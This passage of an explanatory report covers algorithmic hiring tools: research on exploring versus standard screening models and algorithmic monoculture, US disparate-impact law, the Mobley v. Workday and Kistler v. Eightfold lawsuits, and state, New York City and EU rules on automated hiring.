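The algorithm that Li and colleagues tested is built to run such experiments deliberately. A standard model picks the applicants with the best predictions, and this exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

If Nora's bonus were 3 points and Sam's were 20, Sam would beat her 70 to 53. According to Recruiting News Network, the bonus reflected details such as an unusual college major, a different part of the country or a unique work history.

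| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees to less than half the screeners' figure, and the exploring model raised it to two and a half times that figure. Both models chose more women than the screeners did. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the exploring model still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did. Li says in a statement from MIT Sloan that commercial vendors of hiring software commonly use the standard approach.

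Because the models' hiring rates are partly inferred, Li and colleagues also looked at applicants who got an interview only because their application happened to go to a lenient screener. In this group, applicants the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

No company has used the exploring model in this study to choose real interviewees. Li and colleagues ran it on past records, and it could learn only from people a human had decided to interview, so it could not try the kinds of applicant every screener rejected. The results are good evidence that employers can reach a much wider range of people by giving up a little certainty. They are weaker evidence that those people do better work, because the main measure was whether the company hired them.

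### When everyone learns from the same few hires

One employer's bad luck with unusual recruits matters less if other employers draw their own conclusions. Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to algorithmic monoculture, but they think its failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling one.

Suppose that unconventional recruits succeed 60% of the time and conventional ones 50%, and that a vendor has data on only five unconventional recruits. The chance that two or fewer of the five succeeded is 32%. If that happens, a model that always follows the best estimate will put their success rate at 40% or less and stop recommending such people, so it will never get the data that would correct its estimate. If four employers each learned from their own five recruits, the chance that all four would make this mistake would be 0.32⁴, or about 1%, but it is 32% if they share one model.

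Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this. When decision-makers always choose what looks best, in the long run separate groups are more likely than one group that shares everything to produce enough information to identify the better option. They then simulated hiring with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, in which firms took turns hiring the remaining candidate who looked best. Firms with separate information hired better people overall and ended with fewer misjudged candidates.

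They also give reasons to think the problem is manageable. Large online platforms already experiment by showing results that do not look best. A shared model that started with all the firms' combined information led to better hires than the firms made separately, and misjudged about as many people. Two firms can't hire the same person, so most firms have to go further down a shared list and try people they would otherwise have ignored.

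That last reason is weaker for a screen with a cutoff. For the average position, pymetrics recommended about 1,400 applicants, probably many more than the employer needed. An employer with that many to choose from has no need to try anyone below the cutoff, however many other firms are hiring. The simulation also assumes that every firm learns how every recruit performed, including its competitors' recruits, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is implausible.

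### The careers that nobody has followed

Nobody appears to have tracked the later careers of people rejected because of a trait score. Terman followed the children who passed his test, and Cowgill's experiment tracked applicants whom human screeners, not a score, would have rejected. The closest evidence comes from service firms studied by Hoffman and colleagues, where recruits hired despite a poor test result tended to leave sooner. But managers had picked those recruits, and the study did not examine whether they were unusual in other ways.

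A vendor could help fill the gap by linking its stored scores to later employment records, with applicants' consent. If the cutoff were 0.50, people who scored 0.49 and 0.51 on the same model would be nearly identical, so a difference in their later earnings would show the effect of rejection on earnings. The comparison would not show how well people with much lower scores would have done the job.

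## What the law requires of a hiring score

No US federal law requires a hiring test to predict performance. An employer normally has to defend a test's validity only after someone has shown that the test disadvantages a protected group. This kind of challenge is called a disparate impact claim, and it covers neutral practices that unjustifiably disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

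### From Griggs to the three-step test

The claim comes from a case about ability tests. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company kept Black workers at a North Carolina power plant in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to the better-paid departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two tests. One was the Wonderlic, a short test of general intelligence, and the other covered mechanical reasoning.

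In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Black workers who had challenged the company's use of two tests, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power had never checked whether the tests predicted performance, and white employees hired before it required them were doing the same jobs well. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included these two, an impact ratio of 0.10.

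A 1989 Supreme Court decision made such cases harder to win, and Congress responded by writing the test into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that serves the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

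If an employer screens with an ability test and Black applicants pass at 0.43 times the white rate, that is enough for step one, provided the numbers are large. The employer then presents a study showing that the test predicts performance. At step three, the applicant can cite the revised estimates, in which structured interviews have a higher validity than ability tests (0.42 against 0.31) and a much smaller racial gap. The employer can reply that it can't interview 10,000 people, and courts do take cost into account. The two methods were equally valid under the old estimates, so the revision has probably strengthened the applicant's argument.

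### Validity evidence as a defence

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), issued by four federal agencies, contain the four-fifths rule and also set out what the agencies accept as proof that a test is job-related. An employer can show that the test is a sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist, but the Guidelines do not allow this method for traits such as intelligence, aptitude and personality. A trait score usually needs a study that correlates scores with job performance, and the correlation must be statistically significant at the 5% level.

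The Guidelines set no minimum correlation. The smallest one that counts as significant depends on the number of people studied:

smallest significant r ≈ 1.96 / √(number of people)

| People in the study | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 150 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

The average raw correlation for ability tests in this century's studies is 0.16. A firm with 50 staff could use a typical test and fail to prove that it works, while a firm with 10,000 could validate a nearly useless one. The Guidelines partly address this problem by calling for close review when a weak correlation from a large study accompanies a large adverse impact, and by letting an employer use another firm's study if the jobs are similar enough. They do not accept a test's reputation or the seller's promotional material as evidence.

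Courts can also reject a poor study. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court faulted a paper mill's validation of its tests, mainly because supervisors had compared workers by a vague standard and because the study covered experienced, mostly white employees, while the applicants were younger, less experienced and often not white. Most research on hiring tests still uses supervisors' ratings of current staff, and the Guidelines allow such studies if they are done carefully.

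Accurately identifying current staff would probably not be enough to validate a pymetrics-style model, because resembling the staff is not the same as performing well. But the employer would have to defend the model only if it had an adverse impact, since the Guidelines expressly do not require employers to validate a test without one. This gives vendors a stronger legal reason to even out pass rates than to check whether their tests predict job performance.

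### The ban on adjusting scores by race

The simplest way to even out pass rates is to score each group separately. In the 1980s, many US employment offices did this by reporting results on the General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. Suppose white applicants averaged 100 points and Black applicants 92. A white applicant with 100 and a Black applicant with 92 would both appear at the 50th percentile, and the office would refer them to employers as equals.

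The National Academy of Sciences committee that criticised the battery's validity estimates in 1989 supported a form of score adjustment. It reasoned that an imperfect test wrongly rejects a larger share of the capable people in the lower-scoring group. Opponents thought that scoring two people differently because of their race was itself discrimination, and Congress agreed. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disability is not on the list, so the ban does not stop employers from giving a dyslexic applicant extra time.

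Discarding a test after seeing the results is also risky. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates had scored high enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who did well, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone while they are designing it. The pymetrics search for a model with little adverse impact is probably permitted, because it happens before anyone applies and every applicant for the job is then scored with the same formula. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that kind of search.

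### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than an employer. Thousands of employers use Workday's software to collect and sort applications. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and been rejected every time, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

Workday argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers, not software companies. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional tasks to it, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be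 an agent if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used it unknowingly could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) had supported Mobley. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate.

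She accepted his run of rejections as plausible evidence of a disparity. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if the chance of an offer were 2% each time, 13% of people would be. His rejections were enough to start a case, but proving step one will require pass rates for whole groups.

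#### Assessments and résumé ranking

Winston and Cooks (2024), in *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, allege that many employers, including Duke Energy in August 2019, required Mobley to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. They say that such tests are illegal inquiries about disability and that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on them. They also allege that a Workday feature for connecting pymetrics assessments relies on models trained only on current staff. Finally, they argue that the college and long work history on Mobley's résumé could reveal his race and age.

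Workday told the court that the connector only lets employers use other companies' AI, though it offered no evidence for this at the time. The dispute has since moved towards résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists three features from Workday's latest brief: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. None of them is a personality or reasoning test, so a ruling on them would help settle when a vendor is liable, but not whether any particular trait score is lawful.

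#### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants, is the same for all of them. Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and it mainly leads the court to notify people who might want to join. More than 15,000 people have joined.

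Several rulings followed in 2026:

- On 6 March Lin held that applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, so a later appeal could end the age claims. In July she refused to let Workday appeal on this point immediately, Law360 reports.
- On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday's lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice, which made it privileged. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants.
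- On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she let one plaintiff argue that the software treats signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a reason to reject people.

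The plaintiff in that last ruling has survived cancer and has asthma. Lin had dismissed the plaintiff's disability claim in March because it did not explain how the software could detect a physical illness. HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* also describes such detection as doubtful. The software could more plausibly detect illness from gaps in employment, which appear on the résumé, than from a personality test.

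The ruling on bias tests may matter most for the evidence. Workday tests its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results and must seek applicants' data from hundreds of employers. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include applicants' ages.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because most applications fail at any employer, so such reports would not reveal a modest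 difference in pass rates. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: a score as a consumer report

Erin Kistler and a second applicant sued Eightfold AI, another vendor, in California in January 2026, on claims that do not require group statistics. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked applicants by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent.

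Their theory is that such a ranking is a consumer report, like a credit check. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, that term covers information about a person's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in hiring. If courts accept this theory, employers would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The vendor would have to investigate errors that applicants report. Applicants could claim $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations without proving that they lost a job because of the score.

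Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a hiring score depends on whether the vendor acts as a reporting agency or only supplies software that processes an employer's own files. A vendor that stores an applicant's game results and reuses them when the applicant applies to another employer, as pymetrics does, looks more like an agency than one that keeps each client's data separate. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that hiring scores could be consumer reports under the act, but it withdrew the statement in May 2025.

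The Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. This would help an applicant whose profile contains somebody else's job history, but probably not one whose score is based on correct data and still does not predict performance.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and told the attorney general and the EEOC to review their pending cases. The order's main stated reasons are that disparate-impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ, pushes employers to balance their staff by race, and discourages them from using job-related tests.

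The first reason overstates the law, because an employer that can show its test is job-related meets its burden at step two and wins unless the applicant finds a better alternative. The third reason is somewhat convincing for small employers, which may be unable to study enough people to prove that a reasonable test works. It is less convincing for a vendor with records of millions of applicants.

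The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The agency, which backed Mobley in 2024, has therefore largely stopped bringing this kind of case. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, though these rules were not the basis for ordinary hiring cases. A president can't repeal a statute, so the 1991 Act still lets applicants sue, but they now have to find their own lawyers and pay for their own statistics.

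### What the states have done

Several states have moved the other way. Most of their rules concern notice and discrimination, and few mention whether a tool works.

| State | Rule | Starts | What it asks about validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights rules on automated hiring tools | 1 October 2025 | Proof of job-relatedness, as a defence |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Can matter if an applicant opts out |
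| Colorado | Notice, explanation and human review | 1 January 2027 | Nothing |
| Connecticut | Use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026 | Nothing |
| Illinois | Ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect, with notice to applicants | 1 January 2026 | Nothing in advance |
| New Jersey | Disparate-impact rules that cover automated tools | 15 December 2025 | Proof of necessity, as a defence |

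California's civil rights rules make bias testing relevant evidence for either side, so an employer that never tested its tool is in a weaker position. The rules also require employers to keep the tool's data for four years, and those data could supply the evidence that the Mobley plaintiffs lack.

The state's privacy rules come closest to requiring that a tool work. They apply when software replaces or largely replaces human judgement, and they generally let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating.

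In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious law, which required "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed it to the end of June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law. Connecticut's provision, part of a wider AI law, SB 5, stops employers from blaming the software but creates no new duty to test anything. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state.

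Illinois also bars employers from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain how AI will analyse a recorded interview and to get the applicant's consent before using it.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use an automated tool to score or classify applicants. They must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, does not cover age or disability, and does not require evidence that the tool predicts performance.

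For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Because impact ratios usually fall as the cutoff rises, an employer that passes only the top tenth could publish a ratio that satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the ratio at its actual cutoff does not. Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies, which can hide differences at individual positions.

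Few employers seem to publish audits of their hiring tools or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

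The city has done little to check whether employers comply. A December 2025 audit of its enforcement by the New York State Comptroller found that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its helpline were misrouted. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but applicants rarely know enough about a tool to complain.

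### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and regulates them even if no one has complained. Providers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers must assign someone competent to oversee it and tell applicants about its use. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

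These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by the starting date are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions or tone of voice, except for medical or safety reasons, and it covers recruitment, according to the Commission's guidelines. Software that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from a recorded voice is therefore illegal in the EU. The ban does not cover scoring a transcript of the same interview, or a test like Emotify, which asks applicants to identify emotions in other people's faces.

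The Act goes further on validity than most American rules. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but they measure accuracy against the purpose they declare. A vendor that claims to predict job performance would need evidence about performance, while one that claims only to find applicants who resemble a client's best staff might meet the requirement by showing that its model recognises those staff.
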